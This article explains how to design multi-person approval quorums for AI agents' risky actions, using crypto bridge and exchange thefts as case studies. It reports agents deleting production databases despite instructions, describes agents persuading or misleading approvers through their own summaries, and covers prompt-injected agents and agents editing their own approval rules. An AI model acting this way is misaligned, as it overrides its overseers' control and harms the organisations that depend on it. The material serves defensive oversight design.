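# Designing human approval quorums that resist manipulation by the AI system they oversee

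## What an approval quorum is and what it is meant to stop

An approval quorum is a rule that an action may go ahead only after a set number of designated people approve it. Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's servers asks to delete the live database that holds customers' records. It says that the data has moved to a newer system and that the old copy costs money to keep. The company has three designated approvers, and the deletion runs only if at least two of them approve. If one approves and the other two refuse or never answer, the database stays.

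Agents have already deleted databases like this one. In April 2026, a coding agent erased the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and all its backups, causing a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reported that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to proceed without human approval.

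A model can read instructions like these and proceed anyway, so the software that carries out the action has to enforce the quorum. The AI company Anthropic explains in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that the program enforces the permission rules, while written instructions shape only what the model tries to do.

### Counting approvals and signatures

A quorum is usually written as k-of-n, meaning that any k approvals from n eligible approvers are enough. The database rule above is 2-of-3. A false yes requires k approvals, and blocking an action requires n − k + 1 refusals or absences. Under a 5-of-9 rule, both numbers are five. Under a 2-of-5 rule, a false yes requires two approvals and a block requires four refusals or absences, so the rule favours approval.

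A quorum helps because several people would have to make a mistake before a harmful request passed. Suppose each of three approvers would wrongly pass a harmful request with probability p, independently of the others. A 2-of-3 quorum then passes it with probability 3p² − 2p³. If p is 0.1, this is 0.028, compared with 0.1 for a single approver. If p is 0.5, the quorum is no better than a single approver, and above 0.5 it is worse, because only two of the three need to err. The benefit also disappears if the mistakes have a common cause, such as a screen showing false information or a convincing message that misleads several approvers at once. If either all three approvers believe the same false message or none does, the probability of passing the request is p again, however many approvals are required.

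In many systems an approver, called a signer, approves by producing a cryptographic signature, a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that anyone can check. A multisig is an account that acts only when it receives enough separate signatures, each attributable to one key. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, by Boneh and Komlo, gives the example of a bank where three of five executives must authorise a transfer. The transfer carries a signature from each approver's personal key, so if it turns out to be fraudulent, the bank can see which three keys approved it. Bitcoin's multisig accounts work this way.

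A threshold signature starts from one key instead of several. Each participant holds a share of it, and enough of them together produce one signature. Boneh and Komlo describe a web server whose secret key an organisation splits among several machines. An outsider who checks the signature learns neither which machines took part nor how many had to. (Cryptographers often use "threshold signature" for both arrangements and call the bank's version accountable and the server's private.)

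That secrecy is useful to the server's owner, because an attacker cannot tell how many machines to break into. It is a drawback when something has gone wrong and people need to know who agreed to it. Boneh, Partap and Rotem argue in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* that if trustees sign a rogue transaction, the signature should identify the ones responsible. Boneh and Komlo propose an intermediate design, in which the signature looks private to the public but the holder of a special tracing key can identify the signers. The attributable kind looks like the better default for approving an AI agent's actions, though it identifies only the keys used. It cannot show whether a key was stolen or whether the signer understood the request.

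### Why so much of the evidence comes from bridges

Cryptocurrency has an unusually public record of attacks on quorums. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a bridge is a service that locks assets on one blockchain and releases matching assets on another. For example, a customer who deposits ten coins in the bridge's account on the first chain receives ten matching tokens on the second, and can later return the tokens to get the coins back.

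The two blockchains connected by a bridge cannot read each other. The receiving chain must trust someone to report what happened on the sending chain (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, *Lessons Not Learned*, 2026). Many bridges give that job to a small group of signers, and the bridge's program pays out once it counts enough valid signatures. Deposits stay in a shared pool until their owners withdraw them, so a popular bridge can come to hold hundreds of millions of dollars protected by the same few keys it started with. Harmony's bridge required signatures from two of five keys, and attackers who obtained two keys took about $100 million (*Hedge Funds on a Swamp*, 2025).

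Ahmadvand and colleagues catalogued 72 bridge hacks between June 2021 and July 2026, with reported losses of $3.52 billion. In 11 of them, which account for $1.095 billion, the attackers gained enough signer keys to approve a release. Bugs in the bridges' code cost more, $1.93 billion across 43 hacks, and a better quorum is little help against those.

Attackers do not always need the keys. The Ronin bridge lost about $600 million in 2022 because one company had access to five keys. But the exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in 2025 because its approvers signed something different from what they were shown. Blind signing is approving a request without being able to read what it will do.

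### How agent products ask for approval

An AI agent acts through tools, defined operations such as running a command, writing a file or cancelling an order. Developers can mark a tool as needing approval. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes what happens when the model calls such a tool. The software records an interruption instead of running the tool, then returns the pending request and the saved state of the run. The developer's application collects a yes or a no, and the same run resumes where it stopped. In one system covered by Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, the wait can last months.

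Products differ in how much a single approval covers. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some ask for one decision on a whole plan, some show each change to a file, and others ask the user to widen the agent's permissions.

The agent usually writes what the approver reads. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* documents a developer kit in which a request to run a shell command includes the command and a plain-language description of it, both written by the model. In a sample prompt, the description "Run the test suite" appears above the command `npm test`. Only the command runs, and nothing in the kit forces the description to match it, but a hurried approver will find the description much easier to read.

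Designers disagree about how much of the agent's own account a reviewer should see. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends including the agent's reasoning in a review request so that the reviewer can decide quickly. Anthropic does the opposite for Claude Code's automated reviewer. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it removes the agent's messages and descriptions of commands because the agent could talk the reviewer into a wrong decision with a persuasive rationalisation. A human approving a Claude Code command still sees the description. Tests with simulated approvers in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) favour removal. A trustworthy display did not protect an approver who decided from the agent's explanation unless the design withheld that explanation.

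An approved action normally runs as requested, but it can be changed first. Anthropic's kit lets the developer's application alter the command between approval and execution, for instance to confine it to a safe directory, and the model is not told. An approver can also choose not to see similar requests again, in which case Claude Code saves a standing rule and runs later matching commands without human review. *HGC* (2026), a design for keeping control of agents inside an organisation, separates the decision to allow an action from the step of sending it. The preview that a reviewer approves must stay tied to the exact version that will execute, and the software checks authority and approval again just before sending. This tie is generally called action binding, and under it any change to the action voids the approval.

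Most of these products request approval from only one person. Cloudflare is an exception, with sample code that counts approvals towards a required number and rejects a second approval from the same user. Convening several people for every command would not make sense, so a quorum is best kept for the few risky or irreversible requests, such as the database deletion. AWS requires explicit approval for actions of this kind, but lets an agent take others alone or while notifying an operator. In August 2026 Anthropic began making its automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, replacing most prompts for human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

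### The two threats, and how far they resemble theft

One threat is an agent that argues for a harmful action, whether or not it intends harm. Anthropic lists overeager agents, which take more initiative than the user would allow, and agents that make honest mistakes, such as treating a shared resource as a disposable test copy. It also lists misaligned models, which pursue goals of their own, though it had not seen one in practice when it published the list. The three can look alike to an approver because each may come with a fluent explanation of why the action is fine, and even a sincere explanation can mislead.

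The other threat is a compromised agent, which is one that an outsider has steered. The outsider plants instructions in a web page, file or message, and the agent reads them while doing its job and begins to work towards the outsider's ends. Its request still reaches the approvers through the usual channel and under the usual name.

Theft from a bridge or an exchange resembles both cases in that someone, or something, wants approval for an action that should be refused, and the approval requirement is there to prevent a loss that may be permanent. The thefts therefore show how a quorum can collect the required number of approvals and still let the wrong action through.

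Quorums that guard against theft are a poorer guide when the requester is an AI agent. A thief is usually an outsider, and a signer who understood the thief's transfer would refuse it. An agent is an insider that makes many legitimate requests, so its approvers have good reason to expect the next one to be legitimate too. A request to delete an old database, for example, may well be right. Proof that the request came from the company's own agent would expose many impostors, but it wouldn't show whether the deletion is wise. The agent can also try again after a refusal. In Anthropic's kit, the model receives the reason for the refusal and may adjust its approach. This helps with honest work, but it also gives a requester intent on a harmful action a hint about what to change.

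Some of the differences favour the defender. A company can edit its agent's messages and switch the agent off, which it cannot do with a thief. It can also log everything the agent does, limit what the agent can access, and decide how much of the agent's argument reaches the approvers.

An approval can fail at several points, and a sound arrangement at one of them does not make up for a weak one elsewhere:

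- Who holds the keys. A 2-of-3 rule protects little if one person can use two of the keys. At the bridge Multichain, which lost about $126 million in 2023, one party controlled the whole signing system, according to Ahmadvand and colleagues. Cloudflare's sample code compares user identifiers, so it would not notice one person with two accounts. Time matters as well: an attacker who steals one key share a week eventually has enough, which is why Boneh and colleagues want signers to replace their shares regularly.
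- What approvers see. Approvers rarely inspect an action directly. They look at a screen that some program has filled in, and if all of them rely on that program, one falsified display misleads them all.
- What they are told. The screen may show the command correctly while the reasons for it are false. Approvers need independent evidence, meaning information about the action that does not come through the system making the request.
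- When the approval is used. Deleting a database may be safe on Monday, while a backup exists, and ruinous on Friday, when it does not. An approval that never expires lets whoever holds it choose the moment. A timelock, a compulsory delay between approval and execution, gives people a chance to cancel.
- Who can change the rule. An agent that can edit the list of approvers, or lower k from two to one, has no need to persuade anybody. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for running scientific computing jobs with agents, lets an agent edit files in the user's project freely but by default asks before it writes elsewhere in the user's home directory, because such a write could alter the agent's own permissions. The form of signature matters here too. A Bitcoin multisig reveals at least part of its signing rule on the blockchain, whereas the holders of a threshold key can change who may sign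 without any visible transaction, as *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) points out.

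## Ronin, 2022: five keys within reach of one company

Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis built for players of its online game, Axie Infinity. A bridge connects it to Ethereum, a much larger blockchain, so that players can move money in and out. In early 2022 the bridge relied on nine validators, which are servers that check transactions and sign the valid ones. The bridge paid out any withdrawal that five of them had signed.

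On 23 March 2022 an attacker forged two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a token that tracks the dollar. The ether alone was worth about $590 million at the time, according to The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024). The FBI later attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a hacking organisation based in North Korea.

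### How one intrusion produced five signatures

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, so it was one signature short of approving withdrawals alone. The company's post-mortem, Ronin Network's *Back to Building*, traces the fifth signature to a temporary arrangement with the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran another validator. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more users than its systems could handle and asked the DAO to help distribute free transactions. The DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked that permission.

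Sky Mavis staff were receiving a steady stream of spear-phishing messages (deceptive messages tailored to the recipient), and one employee fell for one. The attacker used that employee's access to enter the company's systems and reach its four validators. Those systems also included a server that handled free transactions. Because the old permission still worked, the attacker could use that server to get the Axie DAO's signature as well.

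Sky Mavis had no proper system for monitoring large outflows. It discovered the theft six days later, on 29 March, after a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether.

Ronin Network's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis required only five signatures because some validators fell behind the network or got stuck while catching up. With a higher threshold, a few stalled servers could have delayed legitimate withdrawals. The low threshold was much more dangerous because one company had four of the keys.

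Ronin's validators signed withdrawals without requiring a person to read them first. The theft therefore provides good evidence about who controls approvals but very little about how well people judge requests.

### Counting controllers

To estimate how much protection the bridge lost, suppose an attacker has a probability of 0.1 of obtaining any one of its nine keys, independently of the others. The probability of obtaining exactly i keys is C(9, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9⁹⁻ⁱ, where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys from nine. Summing this from i = 5 to 9 gives the probability of obtaining at least five keys, which is about 0.0009, or roughly one in 1,100.

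Now suppose that a single break-in, again with probability 0.1, yields five of the keys. The other four can't reach the threshold by themselves, so the probability of a false approval is 0.1. That is more than 100 times higher than before, even though there are still nine keys and the rule still requires five.

The same method works for other arrangements, treating every key outside the linked group as independent:

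| Rule | Keys that fail together | Probability of a false approval |
|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | None | 0.0009 |
| 5-of-9 | Four | 0.041 |
| 5-of-9 | Five | 0.1 |
| 8-of-9 | Four | 0.00005 |
| 8-of-9 | Five | 0.0004 |

The second row is Ronin without the leftover permission. An attacker inside Sky Mavis would still have needed one of the five other validators, and the chance of getting at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. Multiplying by the 0.1 chance of getting into Sky Mavis gives 0.041. Holding four keys at one company therefore raised the risk by a factor of 46, and the leftover permission multiplied it by about another two and a half. The 0.1 is only illustrative, and a different value would change these ratios.

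The useful measure is therefore the smallest number of controllers who can reach the threshold together, rather than the number of keys. A controller is any person, company or computer system that can produce an approval alone, whether by owning a key, holding a permission or administering the machine where the key is stored. For Ronin, the smallest number was two when counted by ownership, but only one when counted by actual access.

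The same way of counting applies to people who approve an AI agent's actions. If three managers each have an account but one administrator can reset all three passwords, that administrator can approve anything alone. If the agent maintains the managers' login server, the agent, or an outsider who has steered it, may be able to do the same.

### Would the remedies have stopped the theft?

Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five signatures to eight as soon as it discovered the theft. The new threshold would have stopped the attacker, who had only five signatures. But any two missing validators can now block a withdrawal. If each validator is offline a tenth of the time, independently of the others, a 5-of-9 bridge stalls about 0.09% of the time and an 8-of-9 bridge about 23% of the time. Sky Mavis had chosen five to avoid such stalls, so the higher threshold was practical only if the validators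 also became more reliable.

The company also added validators. It had 11 by the post-mortem, with a target of 21 within three months and more than 100 eventually. Ronin Network had named the small validator set as the root cause, and the post-mortem credits the additional validators with fixing the vulnerability. That explanation is incomplete, because one intrusion would still have been enough if Sky Mavis had run 11 of 21 validators under an 11-of-21 rule. New validators help when other organisations run them on their own machines and Sky Mavis cannot sign for them. Sky Mavis dealt with the intruder by replacing its own validators and moving to separate infrastructure, but a later intruder could still find several keys in one place.

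Human review of large withdrawals looks like the best of the remedies. Ronin Network promised that withdrawals as large as the stolen ones would require human interaction. Under that rule, the five stolen keys would not have been enough. But the reviewer would need a separate login and a separate source of information, or an attacker inside the company could take over the review as well.

The published roadmap does not require temporary permissions to expire or set a schedule for reviewing them. The closest item is a commitment to "zero trust", a security approach that checks every connection against the company's policies. That check would have caught the old permission only if someone had updated the policy. An expiry date in December 2021 would have been simpler and would not have depended on anyone remembering.

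### August 2024: a threshold of zero

Two years later the bridge had 22 operators, and at least 70% of them had to approve a withdrawal, according to the security firm Three Sigma. If each operator's vote counted equally, a withdrawal needed at least 16 approvals. On 6 August 2024 an upgrade accidentally reduced the requirement to zero.

The bridge's program calculated the required votes as 70% of the operators' total voting weight. The upgrade included two set-up functions, but the developers ran only the second. Because they skipped the first, which should have recorded the total weight, that total stayed at zero. The required vote was therefore also zero, and any signature was enough. The developers had deployed the new version without an audit.

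The first withdrawal came 48 minutes after the upgrade, when an automated trading bot copied an attempted exploit found among pending transactions. Two withdrawals removed about 4,000 ether and 2 million USDC, worth about $12 million in total. The people behind them were white hats, hackers who report flaws instead of profiting from them. They returned the money and received a $500,000 reward.

The bridge held more than $850 million at the time, The Block reported, but a limit on each withdrawal kept the loss small. Each of the two withdrawals was the largest the bridge allowed for that asset. Under the same limit, the 2022 thief would have needed 44 withdrawals to take the ether. Such a limit mostly gives a team time to respond, and in this case the team paused the bridge about 40 minutes after the first withdrawal. Ronin Network (2024) then announced an audit and said it intended to move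 the bridge away from its existing structure.

More independent operators would not have helped here, because the program no longer required approval from any of them. Anyone who can change the approval software can remove the quorum requirement, deliberately or by mistake, so a change to that software needs at least as much scrutiny as the actions it controls. The program can also be written to refuse every request if the threshold falls below a fixed minimum, such as two. A team can test an upgrade by submitting a request with too few approvals and checking that the program rejects it.

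### Chainflip: 150 validators and one flaw

Chainflip, a service for exchanging assets between blockchains, had a much larger quorum than Ronin. According to Molly White, who catalogues cryptocurrency failures, it splits its signing key among 150 validators, needs 100 of them to sign, and replaces the key every three days. An attacker still took about $12.6 million on 21 November 2026, nearly everything in its Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults, using valid signatures that the network had never requested.

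Chainflip published a preliminary cause two days later. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), anyone who put up a minimum deposit could register as a candidate validator, and the existing validators would then accept connections from that candidate. The attacker registered, never joined the active group, and apparently used these connections to exploit a flaw in a third-party networking library used by the validator software. The attacker could then run programs on the validators' machines and copy their shares of the key. Chainflip says it has not fully confirmed some of these steps.

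If each share had an independent 0.1 chance of being lost, the probability of losing at least 100 of 150 would be about 10⁻⁶². A probability that small is mainly evidence that the independence assumption was wrong. The validators shared a library, and a flaw in it affected all of them, whoever owned the machines. Counting controllers is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Approvers from ten different companies are still exposed to one flaw if they all use the same approval app.

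Replacing the key every three days is meant to protect against an attacker who collects shares slowly. It did not help much either, because the first theft came less than 20 hours after the attacker registered.

The problems in Chainflip's response were foreseeable from Ronin's history. An automated monitor posted a warning eight minutes after the first theft, but it had given false alarms before, and Chainflip had not yet connected it to the system that alerts staff. The attacker emptied the Ethereum vault 22 minutes after the warning, and a team member raised the alarm half an hour after that. New keys were active by 08:22, but the attacker took another 10.5 bitcoin at 11:24 because the stolen key still worked for the bitcoin left in the old vault, according to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*. The Axie DAO's permission had likewise remained usable after everyone considered it finished.

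The type of signature also affected what investigators could learn. Ronin Network could match the signatures on the false withdrawals to five particular validators. Chainflip uses a threshold signature, so its investigators may have to examine the machines themselves to work out which shares the attacker used.

### A published rule against concentration

L2BEAT, which monitors and rates Ethereum networks, publishes a rule meant to stop one company from controlling a quorum. The rule applies to rollups, networks that process transactions outside Ethereum and report the results back to it. A rollup may have a security council, a multisig whose members can step in when the rollup's software has a bug. Council members are people and organisations who are supposed to check what they sign, so they resemble the approvers of an AI agent more than Ronin's servers did.

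Under L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, a rollup with a council can earn Stage 1, the middle of three ratings, only if the council has at least eight participants and a threshold of at least 75%. L2BEAT counts signing addresses that belong to the same entity as one participant, then works out the smallest number of entities that could reach the threshold. Ronin needed its controllers counted this way. Members should also be diverse, possibly from different companies and countries, and the project should publish their names or pseudonyms.

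The current specification gives no figure for the share of outside members. Buterin (2022), *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels*, introduced the idea that enough members to block a decision should come from outside the organisation running the rollup. *Security Council*, a page from Base, the rollup run by the exchange Coinbase, still lists this as a Stage 1 requirement. Base's council has 12 member entities, including Coinbase, and nine must approve an upgrade. Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* puts the minimum at 26% of members, since blocking a 75% vote takes more than a quarter of them. Rounded up to whole members, that is three outsiders on a 6-of-8 council and four on a 9-of-12 council.

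Ronin in 2022 would have failed most of this test. Its threshold was 56%, and its nine keys belonged to at most six entities, because Sky Mavis held four of them. It would have passed the outside-member condition on paper, because validators outside Sky Mavis held the other five keys and five were enough to block a withdrawal. But a list of owners would not have shown that Sky Mavis could also sign for one of those outsiders. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, a post on the forum of the rollup Arbitrum, raises a similar concern that checking members' identities cannot rule out that someone else controls them.

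Arbitrum also had a subtler kind of concentration. One council could make changes immediately with nine of 12 votes, and another could make them after a delay with seven of 12. The first was supposed to stop bad decisions by the second, but both had the same 12 members. If seven of them agreed on a harmful change, only five were left to oppose it, and stopping it required nine. Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024) concluded that the real threshold was seven, and the DAO voted to raise the lower threshold to nine. A company has the same problem if it asks an operations team and then a safety committee to approve an agent's action, and the same people sit on both.

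The rule's numbers still depend on members failing independently. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, assumed that each council member fails independently with probability 0.1. A 6-of-8 council then approves something wrong with a probability of about 0.00002, compared with 0.003 for a 4-of-7 council. Buterin warned that real members can collude, or be coerced or hacked in the same way, and considered requiring outside members only a partial remedy.

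L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) examined five councils and reported that social engineering and malware, which often target multisig signers, had not yet succeeded against a security council. It gave much of the credit to selection methods that favour elected, rotating and technically capable members. Not every council meets that standard. The rollup Taiko picked all of its council's members, including some of its own employees, and the team behind Scroll dissolved its council without a vote of the rollup's token holders. The clean record is encouraging but limited evidence, because there are few such councils and it covers only a few years.

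Careful checking takes time. Arbitrum's council needs at least 24 hours on average to act, and L2BEAT notes that an attacker could manufacture an emergency to rush members into signing. Buterin suggests letting any single member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks, so that withdrawals are easy to stop but still hard to approve. At the rollup Optimism, a foundation can pause the network without waiting for the council's ten signatures. The pause ends automatically after six months, and the council can end it earlier and revoke the foundation's power to pause.

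## Bybit, 2025: approvers signed something other than what they saw

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept a large reserve of ether in a cold wallet, an account whose keys stay offline. The wallet was a multisig that required three signatures for each transfer. On the night of 21 February 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, logged on to approve what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's accounts. Half an hour later the finance chief phoned to say that someone had hacked the system, according to The Star's *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025). The wallet had lost 401,347 ether and smaller amounts of three related tokens, together worth about $1.5 billion.

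The FBI blamed Lazarus Group, as it had for Ronin, but this time the attackers stole no keys. Three authorised people gave valid signatures. The web page they used showed the transfer they expected, but the request they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. By August 2026 Bybit had recovered about $48.4 million, roughly 3% of the loss, and exchanges and custodians had frozen another $30.5 million, according to Bybit (2026).

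### One altered page

Bybit's signers worked through Safe{Wallet}, a web service for managing multisigs. One signer proposes a request on its web page, the service passes it to the others, and anyone can submit it to the blockchain once it has enough signatures. The attackers compromised a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February, according to a preliminary account from Safe reported in heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*. They then altered a script in the cloud storage from which signers' browsers loaded the page.

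*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the altered script changed nothing for most users. When one of Bybit's signers approved a transfer, the script swapped in a different request just before signing and restored the original details afterwards, so the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer.

On the day of the theft, many analysts blamed Bybit's own computers. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices, and The Block's *How the largest crypto exchange hack happened* (2025) reported a growing consensus among researchers that Safe was secure. On that theory, the attackers would have had to identify every signer and infect each machine. This seemed so hard that The Block raised the possibility of an insider.

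Five days later, an interim report by the security firm Sygnia overturned this explanation. Sygnia found the altered script on every machine the signers had used, traced it to Safe's cloud storage and found no break-in at Bybit, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). The attackers had restored a clean copy two minutes after the theft. Bybit (2025) said a second firm, Verichains, also found no break-in at the exchange. Safe confirmed that the attack came through a Safe developer's machine. How the attackers got into that machine is less certain, because they deleted their malware and the laptop's command history.

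The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's contracts or source code. Auditing the source code would probably not have caught the attack, because the attackers changed only the copy that browsers received.

### Why more signers would not have helped

A single altered script reached all three signers, and it would have reached 30 just as easily. To infect the signers' laptops instead, the attackers would have had to succeed three separate times.

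Counting who controls the keys would have exposed the weakness at Ronin but not the one at Bybit. Zhou approved the request alongside two other executives, according to Xataka On's *A Group of North Korean Hackers Pulled Off the Biggest Crypto Robbery*, and Safe could not sign for them. The count also has to include sources of information, because the three signers had separate keys but all relied on the same page to see what they were approving.

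Extra signers help only if some of them check the request without relying on the page. Suppose each signer does this with probability c, independently of the others, and anyone who checks notices the mismatch and stops the transfer. A false request that needs k signatures then passes with probability (1 − c)ᵏ. If nobody checks, the probability is 1 however many signatures are required. If c is 0.1, it is 0.73 with three signatures and 0.35 with ten. Raising c to 0.5 lowers it to 0.125 with three signatures, a level that would take about 20 signatures if c stayed at 0.1.

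Bybit also had an automated system that looked for suspicious withdrawals. In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published by Communications of the ACM, a researcher at the security firm Check Point said that such systems mostly look for unusual patterns, and that a transaction people were tricked into approving can look normal. Three or four months before the theft, Bybit had noticed that Safe was not fully compatible with its security systems. Zhou later said the company should have moved to something else.

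### Why the signing device did not stop it

The last check was a hardware wallet, a small device that holds a signer's key and has its own screen. The key never leaves the device, so an attacker who controls the signer's computer cannot sign without the signer's approval. The device also received the real request, so its screen could in principle have exposed the swap.

Zhou, who signed last, said in a livestream that he had not checked the data on his device before signing, according to the security firm CertiK. Checking might not have been enough. Rivas and colleagues compared what a signer would see for the intended request and the false one, and both were mostly long strings of code. The most important difference was that the operation type field had changed from 0 to 1. The new value allowed outside code to run with the wallet's authority, and that code replaced the program governing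 the wallet. Even a signer who understood the field might have approved the request, because Bybit had used the same type legitimately on 14 January to move some tokens. Some devices do not show the fields at all, so signers must approve requests without seeing them.

Rivas and colleagues fault the signers for trusting the page, but also argue that security planning should expect blind signing. That seems right, because a check that requires people to interpret code during a routine task will often fail.

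Action binding did not help either. The blockchain carried out exactly the request the signers had approved, but they had misunderstood it.

Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's servers accepted the original transfer details together with a signature that did not match them. Safe has since added a check for such mismatches, which blocks this version of the swap, but attackers who control the page could still falsify what each signer sees.

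### The remedies and what each assumes

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends verifying each request on a separate secure workstation. This works only if the workstation gets its information by a different route, because even an uncompromised computer that opened Safe's page that night would have shown Bybit's signers the same false transfer.

Radiant Capital, a lending platform, lost about $50 million in October 2024 even though its developers checked their requests with two tools, Safe's page and a simulator. Both tools showed normal transactions while malware on a developer's machine intercepted the data, according to the research firm Four Pillars. This was the reverse of Bybit's problem, where separate machines relied on the same page. A second display should share neither a machine nor a page with the first, because a compromise of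 either could affect both displays.

Signers can also compare hashes. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a request, and any change to the request produces a different hash. Under a procedure from the Security Alliance, the signer enters the details of the intended request into an independent program and compares the resulting hash with the one on the hardware wallet. At Bybit, the two hashes would have differed because the signers intended to approve a transfer but the device had received the takeover request.

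The comparison works only if the device shows the hash of what it is actually signing. Cyfrin, which teaches signers to make this check, calls the device the "ultimate source of truth". The check also depends on signers comparing the whole string every time, including for routine transfers like the ones the attackers imitated. A match shows only that the signer is approving the request they entered, so the hashes would still match if someone proposed a harmful request and the signer copied its details accurately.

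A wallet can also block requests that could change the wallet itself. Trail of Bits recommends disabling the request type used against Bybit. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that can only send ether and tokens, which would also make its requests easier to read. Both options work only if the company can give up some flexibility, and Bybit had used that request type only a month earlier. The company will also eventually need to update the wallet's program, and it should do so through a separate process with stricter approval.

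This looks like the strongest remedy because it does not depend on anyone's attention. But the altered page could have substituted an ordinary transfer to the attackers' account, so the wallet would also need a fixed list of permitted destinations, a restriction Trail of Bits mentions.

On the day of the theft, Safe said that Bybit could have enabled a timelock to delay changes to the wallet, according to The Block. A timelock helps only if someone examines the pending change without relying on the false page. Bybit discovered the theft after the money had gone, but during a delay nothing would have looked wrong, because the money would still have been there. An automated alert could prompt someone to look. Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu (2025) report in *The Bybit Incident* that Check Point's monitoring system classified the transaction as a critical attack in real time. With a timelock, a warning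 like that could have arrived while Bybit could still cancel the change.

### Readable signing in 2026

The remaining remedy is to have wallets describe requests in plain language. On 12 May 2026, a group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched an open standard for this. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) presents the standard as a way to end blind signing and cites Bybit among the losses it contributed to. The device maker Ledger had proposed the underlying format in February 2024.

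Under the standard, a file translates each function of a blockchain program into readable text. A wallet finds the file that matches a request and fills in the values, so a signer might read that they are swapping 1,000 of one token for at least 0.42 of another. In the specification, Ethereum's *ERC-7730*, each program's developers are expected to write its file. According to Ledger, the file only describes the request and never changes it.

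Anyone can submit a description, including a misleading one. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* warns that a description in the public registry is not necessarily safe or approved. Auditors can sign statements that a description is accurate, and each wallet sets which auditors' statements it accepts. Four Pillars notes that nobody specifically pays auditors for this work, so reviews may not keep up with the number of descriptions.

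At the launch, the registry covered only a small fraction of the programs in active use. On 7 May 2026 it held 346 descriptions from 44 projects, including Safe. The device maker Trezor planned full support for late in the second quarter. In *EIP-7730*, a public discussion of the standard, one participant expected people to fall back on blind signing for many years.

Four Pillars argues that the standard could have stopped the Bybit theft if the signers had read on their hardware devices that the request would replace the wallet's program. A description on the computer screen would have been unreliable, because the attackers controlled what appeared there.

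Even on the device, this may be too optimistic. The request pointed to code that the attackers had placed on the blockchain three days earlier, and they had no reason to publish an honest description of it. A device would more likely have shown that no description of the action was available, and the signers would then have been safe only if they refused all such requests. Safe advises its users not to sign what they cannot verify, but that advice is hard to follow while so many legitimate requests are unreadable too.

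### Google's design for compromised workstations

Google requires a second employee to approve many sensitive actions, a practice it calls multi-party authorization. According to *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, the main weakness of this practice in a large organisation is that all the approvers use the same centrally managed workstations. An attacker who can compromise one workstation may be able to compromise them all.

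One solution is to give people a second, more secure workstation. Google found this expensive and hard to sustain, partly because users wanted the same features on both machines. The alternative is a phone with tighter restrictions, such as a limited set of apps and extra network monitoring.

When an engineer sends a risky request from a desktop computer, the production service does not act until a separate approval service has shown the request on the engineer's phone and returned a signed confirmation that the engineer acknowledged it. The phone therefore displays the request that the production service received, even if the desktop showed something different. Bybit's hardware wallets also received the real request, but they could not display it in a form that people could easily understand.

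Google calls the phone check three-factor authorization. It protects against an attacker who controls many workstations, but not against a dishonest employee, who could confirm their own harmful request. Approval by a second person protects against that employee and against the compromise of a single workstation. Barrett and colleagues recommend combining the two, with the requester confirming on the phone and a second person approving on an ordinary web page. At Bybit, this would have shown at least the person proposing the transfer what they were really signing. The combination works only if the phones and the approval service do not share a weakness with the desktops.

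The chapter also recommends asking people to approve small, well-defined operations, so that they can be more confident about what they are authorising. Google (2024) describes tools that run only a predefined set of commands. Safe commands, such as listing how much of a resource is in use, can run without approval, while deleting data requires a second person's approval. Google is describing its own design, not testing it, but the design addresses the problems that Bybit's signers faced.

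A second approver is of little use if they cannot refuse, and an engineer may feel uncomfortable rejecting a request from a manager or from someone standing over their desk. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a doubtful approval to a security team afterwards, or having a share of approvals independently audited.

### When the agent writes the summary

An AI agent that writes the summary its approvers read controls what they see, as the altered page did at Bybit. Suppose three approvers read that an agent wants to delete an old copy of a customer database, but the command would delete the live one. The summary misleads all three, even if the agent confused the two databases by mistake.

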